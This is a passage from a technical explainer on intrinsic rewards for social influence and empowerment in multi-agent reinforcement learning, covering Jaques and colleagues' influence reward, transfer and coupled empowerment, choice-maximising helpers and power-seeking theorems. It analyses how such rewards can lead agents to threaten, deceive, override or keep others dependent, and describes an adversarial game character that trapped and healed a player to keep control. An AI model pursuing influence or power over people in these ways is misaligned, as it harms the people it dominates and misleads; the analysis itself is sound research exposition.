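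In the third version, each agent learns a model that predicts the others' next actions from everyone's latest actions and its own view of the game. It uses these predictions to calculate its own influence, without access to anyone else's network or rewards. The predictions are less reliable for agents it cannot see, so it earns the reward only for influencing agents in view. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that this may encourage agents to stay close together.

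The learned model is the most practical version, but it depends on the agent's view including enough to separate influence from coincidence. If Ana and Ben both react to something that the model leaves out, Ana may appear to influence Ben when she doesn't. Teng, Li and Huang (2026) tested this problem in *CARGO*, a method for cooperative driving, using three simulated vehicles. The second sometimes copied the first and the third sometimes copied the second, while a hidden preference made all three tend towards the same action. A method that ignored the hidden preference often detected influence between vehicles that had none. CARGO, which is designed to infer the preference, made almost no such errors when vehicles copied 20% of the time. When they copied only 10% of the time, it detected one non-existent influence in 68% of cases and another in 57%.

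The learned model can also reveal when Ana overrides Ben, because it predicts his next action after he has seen the result of hers. If Ben sees where the box ended up and always tries to push it back, his next choice depends on Ana's earlier command through the box's position. The command then gives 0.714 bits of information about that choice. Ana therefore earns a reward when Ben resists, though she earned nothing when she overrode him.

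### Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games with five agents each. In both, an agent gains 1 point for each apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents clean a river, and an agent can't collect apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, so a group that picks too quickly destroys its supply. Agents can also fire a beam. The agent that fires it loses 1 point, and any agent it hits loses 50.

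The baseline was A3C, a standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, with no influence reward. Each version of the influence method also had a control with the same added components but no influence reward. One control could see the other agents' actions, another had a message channel that it learned to use from environmental reward alone, and a third learned to predict the other agents. The main results use the best settings from a random search, with five random seeds for each. The table gives the group's total reward at the end of training. It also includes an earlier method, inequity aversion, which penalises agents when their rewards differ too much from the group's and so requires them to see one another's rewards.

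| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C baseline | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, direct access | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence, messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, learned model | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat the baseline in both games. They also beat their controls, which suggests that the reward itself helped, not just the extra information or network parts. The learned model beat inequity aversion only in Cleanup, and the other two beat it only in Harvest.

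The best setting for direct access in Cleanup had one influencer among the five agents and also rewarded the other four for being influenced. Jaques and colleagues found that rewarding the influenced agents sometimes helped. In the lamp-and-box example, Ben would then earn a reward for obeying Ana, regardless of what she told him to do. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) uses both kinds of reward as its main design. Each agent earns one reward for affecting what the other observes, and another for letting its observations of the other affect its own actions.

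#### How the agents gained influence

In one Cleanup run, the single influencer learned to use its movements as a code. The other agents wandered around while waiting for apples, but the influencer moved only when it was going after one. A neighbour that saw it move could infer that an apple was there even if the neighbour could not see the apple, and an agent cleaning the river could infer from the influencer staying still that no apples had appeared yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance of bees.

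The influencer gained this influence by making itself predictable. If it had wandered like the others, its movements would have revealed little about the apples, and its neighbours would have had less reason to react to it. The influence also helped the agents it affected, at least in the moments described.

In a smaller test, one agent was locked in a box, and another could either free it or eat from an unlimited supply of apples. Agents without the influence reward never opened the box. Agents with it opened the box in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps, and their influence reward jumped when they did. This shows that the reward can produce helpful behaviour that selfish agents don't learn. But it worked because freeing the prisoner changed what the prisoner did next. The formula could also reward shutting a free agent in the box, since that would change its behaviour too,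 but the test did not include that option.

#### What the group score leaves out

A group can earn a high total reward while some members do badly. In Harvest, Jaques and colleagues sometimes found that one agent never learned to collect apples, which made the group's total very high because one fewer agent was depleting the supply. They excluded these runs, as earlier researchers had done. They also recalculated the results with a penalty for inequality, and the influence agents still scored higher.

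For comparison, they trained agents with an objective that directly included everyone's reward. These agents raised the group's total in both games but shared it very unequally. In Cleanup, every solution with a total above 20 points left at least one agent with no positive score.

#### Attempts to confirm the results

There is little independent evidence on the original games, and it is less favourable. *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, combined curiosity with empowerment and tested several models in Cleanup and Harvest. It used a different learning algorithm, PPO, and found no conclusive evidence that the added motivation changed the outcome. PPO did not succeed in Harvest at all. The thesis doesn't refute the results of Jaques and colleagues, because they searched for good settings and it did not, but it suggests that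 the gains may depend on the algorithm and on careful tuning.

### Messages that the listener may ignore

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could earn the basic reward by influencing others in an uncooperative way. They argue that the message version avoids this problem because a listener doesn't have to act on a message. The listener's acting policy learns only from environmental reward, so it will respond only to messages that help it obtain that reward. They conclude that influential messages must contain useful information.

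Their results give this argument some support. An agent's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10% of steps, which fits the idea that listeners respond selectively. In those steps, the speaker's symbols and the listener's next actions were closely related, while agents without the influence reward showed almost no such relationship. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the message policy no environmental reward (α = 0), so agents learned to send useful messages from the influence reward alone.

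Agents that others influenced more also tended to earn more reward. Across 100 combinations of settings and seeds, the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This is the most direct evidence that listeners benefited, but agents that have learned the game well may be better both at using messages and at collecting apples. The correlation also compares more responsive listeners with less responsive ones, so it can't show whether either group would have done better without the speaker.

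#### Threats

The argument rules out override, because a message can't move the box by itself, but it doesn't rule out threats. Suppose Ana can fire the beam and signals that she will do so unless Ben leaves a patch of apples to her. If he leaves, he loses 5 points' worth of apples, and if he ignores her, he loses 50 points. The message helps him get more reward, so he learns to act on it, and Ana earns her influence reward. He would have been 5 points better off if she had been unable to threaten him.

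If an agent heeds a message it was free to ignore, this shows only that heeding it was better for the agent than ignoring it, given what the sender would do. Threats also meet this condition, because they are designed to make ignoring them the worse option.

The message version makes threats harder to sustain. An agent loses a point by firing, and its acting policy earns nothing for influence, so the influence reward gives it no direct incentive to carry out its threats. Ben would learn to ignore threats that Ana never carried out. But a threat can still work when the benefit of carrying it out makes up for the lost point, for example because the beam drives a competitor away from the apples. Jaques and colleagues describe signalling in their own agents, not extortion.

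#### Deception

They also note that their claim about useful information might not hold in a single encounter. Their agents meet repeatedly, so a speaker that sends unreliable messages loses its influence over time and has nothing to gain from lying.

Repetition limits lying but need not eliminate it. Suppose apples are equally likely to appear on the left or the right, and Ana lies in four of ten messages. Ben finds the apples six times in ten if he always follows her and five times in ten if he guesses, so he should still follow her. Ana earns a full bit of reward per message, the same as if she always told the truth. She loses influence only when she lies so often that Ben does no better by listening than by guessing.

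The influence reward gives her no reason to lie, but it also gives her no reason to stop at a lower rate. If she wants the apples for herself, her environmental reward can give her a motive to lie. There is a theoretical limit to how far this can go. Jaques and colleagues cite the economists Crawford and Sobel, who found that when messages don't directly affect either side's payoff, how much information they convey depends on how far the two sides' interests agree. As those interests diverge, listeners eventually have no reason to pay attention.

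Ben also needs to keep learning so that he can stop trusting an unreliable speaker. A listener that stopped learning after training with an honest speaker would go on believing a dishonest one.

#### Dependence

A speaker can also gain influence when the listener has no other source of information. Suppose Ben can see the apples for himself half the time and relies on Ana's honest messages otherwise. Her messages change his behaviour only when he can't see, so her reward averages 0.5 bits. If he could never see for himself, it would be 1 bit. The reward therefore gives Ana an incentive to keep Ben uninformed, even if everything she tells him is true.

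In the versions that reward actions, Ana could make Ben depend on her by standing in his way. In the message version, she would have to use what she tells him, for instance by sending him to places with a poor view. Either way, once Ben depends on her, he benefits from listening to her. So a group of dependent agents could show the same positive correlation between being influenced and earning reward that appeared in Cleanup and Harvest.

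### Making the reward depend on whether influence helps

Jaques and colleagues suggested that agents could develop a form of empathy by simulating how their actions affect another agent's expected future reward. Several later methods add a measure of benefit to the influence reward, but differ in whose benefit they count.

*PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) counts the influenced agent's own benefit. Its general formula has three terms, which a designer can weight separately. The first is influence alone, the second is influence multiplied by the influenced agent's reward, and the third is how much the influence changes that agent's expected future reward. In the experiments, multiplying by the other agent's reward led to the highest return, while influence alone led to the most exploration. The experiments used three random seeds and one small task, so the ranking may not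 hold elsewhere.

Multiplying influence by Ben's reward doesn't fully protect him. Suppose he earns 3 points a step when he acts independently and 1 when he obeys Ana. When he acts independently, her influence is 0, so the product is 0. When he obeys, her influence is 0.531, so the product is 0.531 × 1 = 0.531. She earns more by making him obey, even though he loses 2 points a step, because his reward is still positive.

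Measuring the change in what Ben can expect avoids that error, but it requires a baseline. If the baseline is the average over what Ana might otherwise do, she looks helpful whenever she treats him better than usual. If she often fines Ben, for example, she would earn a reward for each day she didn't.

#### Counting the team's benefit

Other methods count the benefit to the whole team. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that strong influence can be harmful. In its example, two predators chase prey. One predator can help by giving way, which has no immediate effect but lets its partner reach a better position later. It can also block its partner's route, which has a large effect and spoils the hunt.

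Yu and colleagues' method compares the predicted futures of an agent's teammates over several steps after the agent's actual action and after alternative actions. It then multiplies the size of the difference by a number between 0 and 1, which is higher when the team does better than expected. They tested the parts of the method separately in a predator-and-prey game and on three maps of a StarCraft combat benchmark, using five random seeds.

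| Version | Predator and prey, final return | StarCraft maps, average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 57.6 | 88.8% |
| Without the team-benefit factor | 47.3 | 84.4% |
| One step ahead only | 41.8 | 82.5% |
| No influence reward | – | 75.6% |

Taking the team's benefit into account improved the results, but looking several steps ahead mattered more. On the StarCraft maps, even the version that ignored benefit did better than the one with no influence reward. These games are fully cooperative, with one reward shared by all teammates, so an agent has less to gain by influencing a teammate badly. The average win rate was highest when agents looked three steps ahead and fell to 68.2% at ten steps, where prediction errors hid the real effects.

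Teng and colleagues judge the influenced agent's action more directly. In their simulation, vehicles must merge from a ramp onto a busy road. The method controls some of the vehicles, and simulated human drivers control the rest. The reward is the product of two quantities. The first is positive if an agent's action made another agent's next action more likely, and negative if it made it less likely. The second is positive if that next action was better for the team than what the other agent would do on average, and negative if it was worse. An agent is therefore rewarded for encouraging helpful actions or discouraging harmful ones, and penalized for the reverse.

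With this rule, Ana would earn nothing for Ben's obedience if the box's destination made no difference to the team. The method also compares her action with an equal mix of all her possible actions, regardless of how often she takes each one. An order she always gives can therefore count as influence, which it could not under the original formula.

Teng and colleagues compared the combined reward with its parts in medium traffic, using three random seeds and 100 test runs for each. A run succeeds if all the vehicles on the ramp merge without any collision.

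| Extra reward | Success | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 9.7% |
| Influence alone | 34.7% | 12.3% |
| Team benefit alone | 16.7% | 17.7% |
| Influence × team benefit | 50.7% | 2.7% |

In merging traffic, rewarding influence alone produced fewer successes than giving no extra reward, although the difference is uncertain with only three seeds. In Cleanup, Harvest and the StarCraft maps, by contrast, rewarding influence helped even when the reward didn't depend on the influence's value. Influence alone may be a worse thing to reward in merging traffic because one vehicle can strongly influence another by cutting in front of it.

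Neither method measures whether the influenced agent benefits. If Ana gains 5 points by making Ben do something that loses him 2 points, the team gains 3, and both methods can treat her influence as helpful. In the earlier Cleanup results, agents that maximised the group's total often left a member with nothing. In the traffic simulation, the team's reward also leaves out the simulated human drivers, so their delays don't count against it.

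Yu and colleagues' factor is also the same for every agent at a given moment, so an agent that gets in a teammate's way can still earn a reward for it if the team is doing well because of someone else. They accept this because they intended the factor as a filter for the team's progress, not as a measure of each agent's contribution.

#### Directing influence at things

*Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead concentrates the agents' influence on important parts of the shared state. This removes the direct incentive to change what other agents do, but it brings back the problem of override, because Ana's command has more influence on the box when she overrides Ben than when he obeys her.

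## Empowerment over one's own state and over another agent's state

An agent's empowerment can be measured over its own state or over another agent's. Shah and colleagues give each agent a sensor that covers only its own future state, so no agent gains directly from controlling another. Transfer empowerment instead measures how much one agent's actions can change another agent's state. The choice of sensor does not by itself determine how agents treat each other. In simulations, agents that maximised control over only their own state still came to dominate weaker partners, while a game character scored on its influence over the player used that influence to protect the player.

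### Other agents as interference

Channel capacity is usually too hard to calculate exactly when states and actions are continuous, so Shah and colleagues approximate it. They start from the path the whole system would follow if nobody acted, and work out how a small push by each agent would change each agent's state a short time later. For two agents, the answers fill a matrix with four blocks:

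| | Ana's actions | Ben's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's future state | F_AA | F_AB |
| Ben's future state | F_BA | F_BB |

F_AA describes Ana's control over her own state, and F_AB describes Ben's effect on it. To score a state, the method uses random trial actions for each agent, which the agents don't carry out. Ana's trial actions are the signal, and the effect of Ben's trial actions on her state is interference.

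Ana's effective noise is the ordinary noise of her sensor plus the variation that everyone else's trial actions cause there. For agent n, it is

Zₙ = Nₙ + Σ_{m≠n} (Cₙ Fₙₘ) S_m (Cₙ Fₙₘ)ᵀ

Here Nₙ is the sensor noise, Cₙ picks out the parts of agent n's state that its sensor covers, and S_m describes how widely agent m's trial actions vary. The agent's empowerment compares all the variation at its sensor with the part that is noise:

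Eₙ = ½ log₂ |Zₙ + (Cₙ Fₙₙ) Sₙ (Cₙ Fₙₙ)ᵀ| − ½ log₂ |Zₙ|

The bars stand for the determinant, which measures the volume over which the readings spread. If the sensor reads a single number, the formula reduces to ½ log₂(1 + signal/noise). Suppose Ana's trial actions produce a variance of 15 at her sensor and the sensor noise has a variance of 1. Her empowerment is then 2 bits. If Ben's actions add 4 to the noise variance, her empowerment falls to 1 bit.

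Each agent has a fixed amount of variation to distribute, and an algorithm called water-filling finds the best way to divide it. Suppose Ana can affect two quantities equally easily, one with a noise of 1 and the other with a noise of 3, and she has 4 units of variation. She should put 3 into the quieter quantity and 1 into the noisier one, so that signal plus noise equals 4 in both, just as water settles at one level in a tank with an uneven floor. This gives her 1.21 bits of empowerment, compared with 1.16 for an even split.

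Her best division depends on Ben's, because his trial actions are part of her noise, and his depends on hers for the same reason. Shah and colleagues therefore update the agents in turn, each responding to the others' latest divisions, until no division changes. The result is a Nash equilibrium. Under certain conditions there is only one, and the procedure reaches it from any starting point.

Ana's score does not include her effect on Ben, F_BA. That effect can matter only indirectly, by changing how Ben divides his budget. Ana can raise her score by reaching states where her own actions affect her more or Ben's affect her less.

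Having scored the states, an agent follows one of two policies. An egoistic agent picks the action that leads to the state where its own empowerment is highest, and an altruistic agent does the same for another agent, m:

- egoistic: choose uₙ to maximise Eₙ(f(x, u))
- altruistic: choose uₙ to maximise E_m(f(x, u))

The function f gives the next state when all agents take actions u in state x. The method models other agents' behaviour in two ways, treating their actions as noise when it scores a state and as zero (doing nothing) when it picks an action.

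### Two pendulums and a tendon

Shah and colleagues first tested two pendulums whose tips are joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent can twist only its own hinge and sense only its own angle. An agent has a lot of control when its pendulum is upright, because a small push soon grows into a large difference in angle. They varied how much torque each agent had.

When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the strong one tended to swing up and stay upright, while the tendon constrained the weak one. When their strengths were similar, both could stand upright together. Each then had high empowerment, but generally less than in states where one agent dominated.

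In a second version, the right-hand agent was altruistic and maximised the empowerment of the left-hand agent, which stayed egoistic. The left-hand agent got upright over a much wider range of torques, including some too weak for it to do so alone. Giving the right-hand agent more torque widened the range further.

The egoistic score has no term that rewards or penalizes holding a partner down. Because the tendon connects the two agents, the strong one constrains the weak one as a side effect of securing its own position, just as Ana takes over the box to keep control of her lamp. The outcome depended on the agents' relative strength, which the experimenters set, and the same objective produced cooperation between equally strong agents.

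### Flocks with and without a leader

The second test used a flock of 125 agents. Each moves at constant speed and tends to turn towards the heading of its neighbours, a rule that physicists use to model flocking. Shah and colleagues also let each agent steer, and its sensor measures only its own heading.

With the turning rule alone, the flock soon moved in a single direction and average empowerment fell steadily. The more closely the agents aligned, the less control each had over its own heading. Egoistic agents resisted this alignment, forming passing filaments and then a band that wrapped around the simulated space, with two streams moving in opposite directions. Their average empowerment stayed much higher.

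Here conformity was enough to make agents lose control, without anyone dominating them. The influence was also very local, as the average strength of the blocks linking two agents fell about 700-fold from the nearest range of distances to the next.

The result depends on the sensor. Shah and colleagues contrast it with earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, whose agents maximised the number of different views they could reach. That objective also amounted to keeping options open, but those agents flocked together and aligned.

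In a further test with 100 agents, one leader was egoistic and the other 99 maximised only the leader's empowerment. The leader's empowerment rose as it moved against the rest of the flock, while the others aligned with each other and so gave up their own freedom of direction. The leader gave no orders; the others served it because of their objective. The leader's empowerment score does not include the freedom they lost.

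### Ana's and Ben's own objects

When Ana and Ben have sensors on their own objects, Ana still scores 1 bit under independence, obedience and override, while Ben scores 1, 1 and 0.007 bits respectively. An egoistic Ana would therefore be indifferent between the three cases. If she were altruistic towards Ben, she would avoid override but have no preference between leaving him free and having him obey.

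Shah and colleagues' calculation of influence leaves out obedience. The block F_BA shows how the box would respond to Ana's command with Ben's own action held at zero. Under override, the command still moves the box, but under obedience the box moves only if Ben moves it, so the block is zero. Ben's tendency to obey is part of his policy, π_B, while the function f describes only what happens once everyone has acted. A score calculated from f alone must therefore be the same for two Bens with the same body and the same box, even if one obeys Ana and the other ignores her.

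The modeller partly decides where physics ends and policy begins. In the flock, turning towards one's neighbours is a habit, but the model includes it in f, so one agent's tendency to follow another does count as influence there. If the model also included Ben's obedience in f, F_BA would no longer be zero.

### Transfer empowerment

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, define transfer empowerment as the capacity of the channel from one agent's actions to another agent's sensor:

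T(A→B) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′_B | s)

They proposed it as one of three guides for a robot that works beside a person. The robot would maximise its own empowerment to keep itself working, and the person's empowerment to keep her safe and unobstructed. It would also maximise the transfer empowerment from the person to itself, so that it remains responsive to her.

One agent's actions can affect another's state directly or through the other agent's own senses and decisions. In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a robot switches off whenever the person comes within a set distance. She can stop it by walking up to it, so transfer empowerment is higher in a ring around her. In another simulation, the robot copies her movements whenever it can see her, so transfer empowerment is high wherever the robot has a clear view of her.

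In the switch-off simulation, the person's transfer empowerment rises exactly where the robot's own empowerment begins to fall. Salge and Polani conclude that control over a shared variable is a limited resource, so if one agent has all of it, the other has none. This is one reason they prefer to measure the person's influence on the robot. Rewarding a robot for its influence on the person would encourage it to take control away from her.

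A person's empowerment differs from her transfer empowerment only if she and the robot have different sensors. Salge and Polani note that the two scores would be identical if both the person and the robot could sense everything. The two researchers would also value one bit of the person's own empowerment more highly than one bit of her influence over the robot.

#### Influence through physics and through policies

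Ana's transfer empowerment over Ben's box is 0 bits under independence, 0.531 under obedience and 0.714 under override. The table compares these values with her empowerment through each of the two routes alone. For the physical route, Ben's choice is treated as noise that does not depend on the command. For the route through his policy, the sensor measures his choice instead of the box.

| Case | Ana's lamp | Ben's box | Ana over the box, physical route | Ana over Ben's choice | Ana over the box, both routes |
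|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obedience | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Override | 1 | 0.007 | 0.714 | 0 | 0.714 |

The last column reflects both kinds of control without distinguishing between them, and the two routes can cancel out. Suppose Ben does the opposite of what Ana says nine times in ten, and her command prevails physically in four of those nine cases. The box then ends up on the commanded side exactly half the time, so her transfer empowerment is 0, even though she has 0.148 bits by the physical route and 0.531 bits over Ben's choice.

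Some influence rewards count only one route. *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (2019) rewards an agent for the information its state and action give about another agent's next state, once the other's current state and action are known:

I(S′_B ; S_A, A_A | S_B, A_B)

Because the formula takes Ben's action as given, it doesn't count anything Ana achieves by influencing which action he chooses. She earns nothing under independence or obedience and 0.758 bits under override, if she uses both commands equally often. The influence reward of Jaques and colleagues instead gives her 0.531 bits for obedience and nothing for override. An agent trained on the first reward would have a reason to override people's actions, while one trained on the influence reward would have a reason to make people obey.

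A policy-only measure can also count compliance as help. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) measures only how an agent's action changes its teammates' action probabilities, and gives the agent credit when they become more certain about which action to take. In the paper's example, one player steps on a key and opens a lock, which gives her partner a path to the target and makes the partner more likely to take it.

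By this standard, Ana would get credit for giving an obedient Ben an order, because the order reduces the entropy of his choice from 1 bit to 0.469 bits. In a team with a shared goal, greater certainty may well result from someone opening a door, but an effective threat also makes Ben more certain of what to do.

#### Putting the other agent's policy into the score

A score can reflect obedience only if it includes a model of how Ben reacts. Salge and Polani point out that the usual empowerment calculation fixes a whole sequence of actions in advance, so agents can't react to each other during the sequence. They regard this as an obstacle to a true multi-agent version.

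Predictions about other people affect an agent's calculated empowerment even when those people don't react to the agent. Salge and Polani calculated empowerment for the same robot and room under two models of how a person there would move. With the more accurate model, the area where the robot expected to lose control shifted and had sharper edges.

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) let the person observe and react at every step. They also average over the robot's policy to get the probabilities of the next state, just as Ana's whole-state score averages over Ben's policy, so the person's empowerment depends on how the robot behaves. The person and the robot act at the same time, so the robot can respond to the person's action only at the next step, and only if that action affected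 the state.

If Ana takes the person's place and Ben the robot's, his obedience can affect her score only if the calculation looks at least two steps ahead. Even then it may add nothing, because Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count the whole sequence of states. If the state records Ana's command, the command adds a full bit to her score as soon as she gives it. The box's later position then gives no further information about what she said. Her score reflects Ben's obedience only if the sensor covers the box and leaves out the command.

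### Companions and adversaries

Coupled empowerment combines an agent's own empowerment, another agent's empowerment and the transfer empowerment between them. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, used it to control a companion in a simple dungeon game. NPCs are non-player characters, which the computer controls. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, changed the signs and weights to produce an adversary. In both games, the character picks the action with the highest expected weighted sum:

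α_own · E(own) + α_player · E(player) + α_transfer · T(character→player)

| Character | Own empowerment | Player's empowerment | Influence on the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Adversary | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.1 |

Influence on the player has a positive weight for both the companion and the adversary, because a character must be able to affect the player to help or harm them. The sign of the weight on the player's own empowerment determines whether the character uses its influence to help or to harm.

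#### What the companion did

The companion shot an enemy that was about to kill the player, even when the enemy posed no threat to the companion. It did so for any positive weight on the player's empowerment, but would have had no reason to if the weight were zero.

The transfer term kept the companion near the player. A narrow corridor lowers a character's own empowerment because it leaves few places to go, so a companion acting only on its own empowerment would have stayed in the middle of its room. With a transfer weight of at least 0.3, the companion followed the player through the corridor. It tended to stay diagonal to the player, where it was close but not in the way.

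At first, the companion also tended to avoid the player's line of fire, because it treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion. Guckelsberger and colleagues added a "trust" rule that ignores any player action likely to reduce the companion's empowerment to zero, and the companion became less inclined to flee.

When enemies threatened both of them, the companion escaped first if the player would only be wounded, but sacrificed itself if the player would otherwise have died.

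#### What the adversary did

In an arena surrounded by lava, the adversary approached the player and blocked the way. When Guckelsberger and colleagues let the adversary push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked every route back.

The experimenters then gave the agent the ability to heal the player. It still pushed the player into the lava, but healed the player just before death, when the player was too weak to get out. Keeping the player alive raised the agent's own empowerment, because it could control a living player, while the player's empowerment stayed low. When the experimenters reduced the weight on the agent's own empowerment, it let the player die.

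An observer who saw only the healing might mistake the adversary for a companion. The example also shows how a person can become a resource for increasing someone else's empowerment, like the box in the first empowerment experiments. The scenarios were hand-built and chosen to display different behaviours, so they show which behaviours coupled empowerment can produce but not how often it produces them.

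#### The same weights for Ana and Ben

Let Ana be the character and Ben the player, with her sensor on the lamp and his on the box. If the calculation of Ana's influence includes Ben's real policy, the weighted sums are as follows.

| Case | Companion's weights | Adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.700 | 0 |
| Obedience | 0.859 | 0.053 |
| Override | 0.418 | 0.568 |

An adversarial Ana would override Ben, but a companionable Ana would not. She would still prefer that he obey her rather than act freely, because his obedience increases her influence without reducing his empowerment.

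This preference would not have appeared in either game, because both characters assumed the player chose among all available actions with equal probability. On that assumption, Ben's choice doesn't depend on what Ana says, and obedience scores the same as independence. Guckelsberger and colleagues recommend better models of the player for both characters. Such a model would improve a companion's predictions but also give it a reason to encourage obedience.

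### Training agents to react

van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, add transfer empowerment to the ordinary reward in order to make teammates more responsive. Agents that train together often learn to rely on each other's habits. They then fail when a partner does something different.

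Their version of transfer empowerment covers the other agent's next action instead of its state:

T(k→j) = max over ω of I(A_k at time t; A_j at time t + 1 | s)

Here ω is a hypothetical policy for agent k, used only to calculate the score. Agent k can affect this score only through agent j's policy, when j notices what k did and responds. The term has a positive sign, and training also adjusts j's policy to increase it, so in the running example Ben would learn to respond to Ana. Jaques and colleagues, by contrast, mainly rewarded the influencing agent.

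Transfer empowerment also differs from their influence reward in using the maximum possible mutual information rather than the actual mutual information. In *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022) explain that actual mutual information is high only when agents vary their actions, which may conflict with following a good strategy consistently. Transfer empowerment can be high even if agents never vary their actions, as long as one would respond if the other did. If Ana always orders "left", she earns no influence reward, but her transfer empowerment over Ben's choice is 1 bit if he would do whatever she ordered. Transfer empowerment therefore includes power that she holds but does not use. Calculating it requires knowing how Ben would respond to an order he has never heard.

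The 2020 experiments compared this reward with two standard learning algorithms, DDPG and MADDPG, and with the influence reward. In one task, a speaker uses just five symbols to guide a listener to one of six landmarks, past obstacles that only the speaker can see. In another, three agents must spread out over three landmarks without colliding.

| Method | Listener reaches target | Listener hits obstacle | Agents cover all landmarks | Agents collide |
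|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 30.1% | 60.8% | 69.3% | 50.0% |
| MADDPG | 40.5% | 49.4% | 80.5% | 53.3% |
| Influence reward | 31.5% | 51.2% | 61.9% | 70.3% |
| Transfer empowerment | 61.1% | 31.1% | 89.9% | 43.3% |
| Joint empowerment | – | – | 95.9% | 13.3% |

Transfer empowerment helped most where the listener had to rely on the speaker. In an easier version with three landmarks, three symbols and no obstacles, it did no better than MADDPG (91.1% against 92.0%). These are averages without a measure of spread, so small differences mean little.

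All the agents in these tasks share one reward, so a speaker gains nothing by misleading a listener. The shared reward matters because the empowerment term does not depend on whether a reaction is good. Van der Heiden and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the ordinary reward to select useful reactions. If Ana's interests differed from Ben's, training him to respond to her would also make him easier to exploit.

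Joint empowerment, the last row of the table, is the capacity of the channel from all agents' combined actions to the next state. Van der Heiden and colleagues introduced it because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents. In a driving simulation with three cars, it cut the collision rate from 12.7% to 5.6% at junctions and from 31.9% to 12.4% on a road with obstacles.

Joint empowerment treats the group as a single organism, so it does not depend on who within the group is in control. If Ana and Ben can coordinate their actions, their joint empowerment is 2 bits under independence, obedience and override. Even under override, they can put the box on either side if Ana commands that side and Ben also chooses it.

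## Maximising the choices open to another agent

A simpler approach than empowerment is to measure how many different situations an agent might end up in, whatever the cause. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2022) trained a helper, called the altruistic agent or altruist, to maximise this variety for another agent, called the leader. The altruist doesn't know the leader's goal and gets no reward when the leader reaches it. The hope is that it will still learn to open doors for the leader, or to keep others from interfering.

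### Three measures of choice

Let S_L be the leader's state n steps from now, if it starts in state s and follows its policy π_L. Franzmeyer and colleagues measure choice in three ways:

- discrete choice: the number of values that S_L takes with positive probability
- entropic choice: H(S_L | s)
- immediate choice: H(π_L(· | s)), the entropy of the leader's next action

Suppose Ben can reach four rooms, and goes to his favourite with probability 0.7 and to each of the others with probability 0.1. His discrete choice is 4, or 2 bits on a logarithmic scale, and his entropic choice is 1.357 bits. Entropy never exceeds the logarithm of the count, and the two are equal only when all the outcomes are equally likely.

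Immediate choice covers only the next step and is based on the assumption that each action leads to a different state. It takes much less computation because it requires only the leader's policy. But if Ben is equally likely to push at a locked door or stand still, his immediate choice is 1 bit, even though he ends up in the same place either way.

Both entropies depend on what the leader tends to do as well as on what it can do. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the leader takes better actions more often, but not always, so its behaviour is most varied when several actions are about equally good. A leader with a strong preference therefore scores low even when many actions are available. An altruist could raise the score by making the leader less sure which action is best. If a sign lets Ben pick the right one of two rooms nine times in ten, his entropic choice is 0.469 bits. If the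 altruist takes the sign down and Ben has to guess, his entropic choice rises to 1 bit, while the discrete count remains 2.

### Choice and empowerment

The leader's effective empowerment is

I(A_L; S_L) = H(S_L) − H(S_L | A_L)

Entropic choice is the first term on the right. If the leader's actions A_L fully determine the outcome, the second term is zero and the two measures agree. The counting version also agrees with empowerment, up to a logarithm. On Klyubin and colleagues' open grid, an agent that can reach 61 cells has a discrete choice of 61 and an empowerment of log₂ 61. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) derives a similar score differently, giving log₂ k to a person who can be sure of fulfilling any one of k goals.

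Entropic choice is larger than empowerment when chance or other people also affect the outcome. A passenger on a bus that turns at random has plenty of entropic choice but no empowerment over the route. Yang and colleagues describe entropic choice as simpler to compute than empowerment because it depends only on the other agent's states, not on their actions. They also point out that measures based on reachable states can miss that a person's own actions matter less and less, since a state may stay within the person's reach only because someone else brings it about.

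### Why more choice might help with unknown goals

Franzmeyer and colleagues use choice as a stand-in for the leader's goal. They justify this with instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for a wide range of goals. An agent that can reach more states is more likely to be able to reach the one it wants.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) makes this idea precise. It defines an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the best the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each final state has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach only one final state can expect a reward of 1/2, one that can choose between two can expect 2/3, and one that can choose among k can expect k/(k + 1).

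The proof compares two actions, one of which leads to a copy of everything the other offers and possibly more. If a reward function favours the smaller branch, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces another that favours the larger branch. So among all the ways of assigning a given set of rewards to the states, at least as many favour the larger branch as the smaller one.

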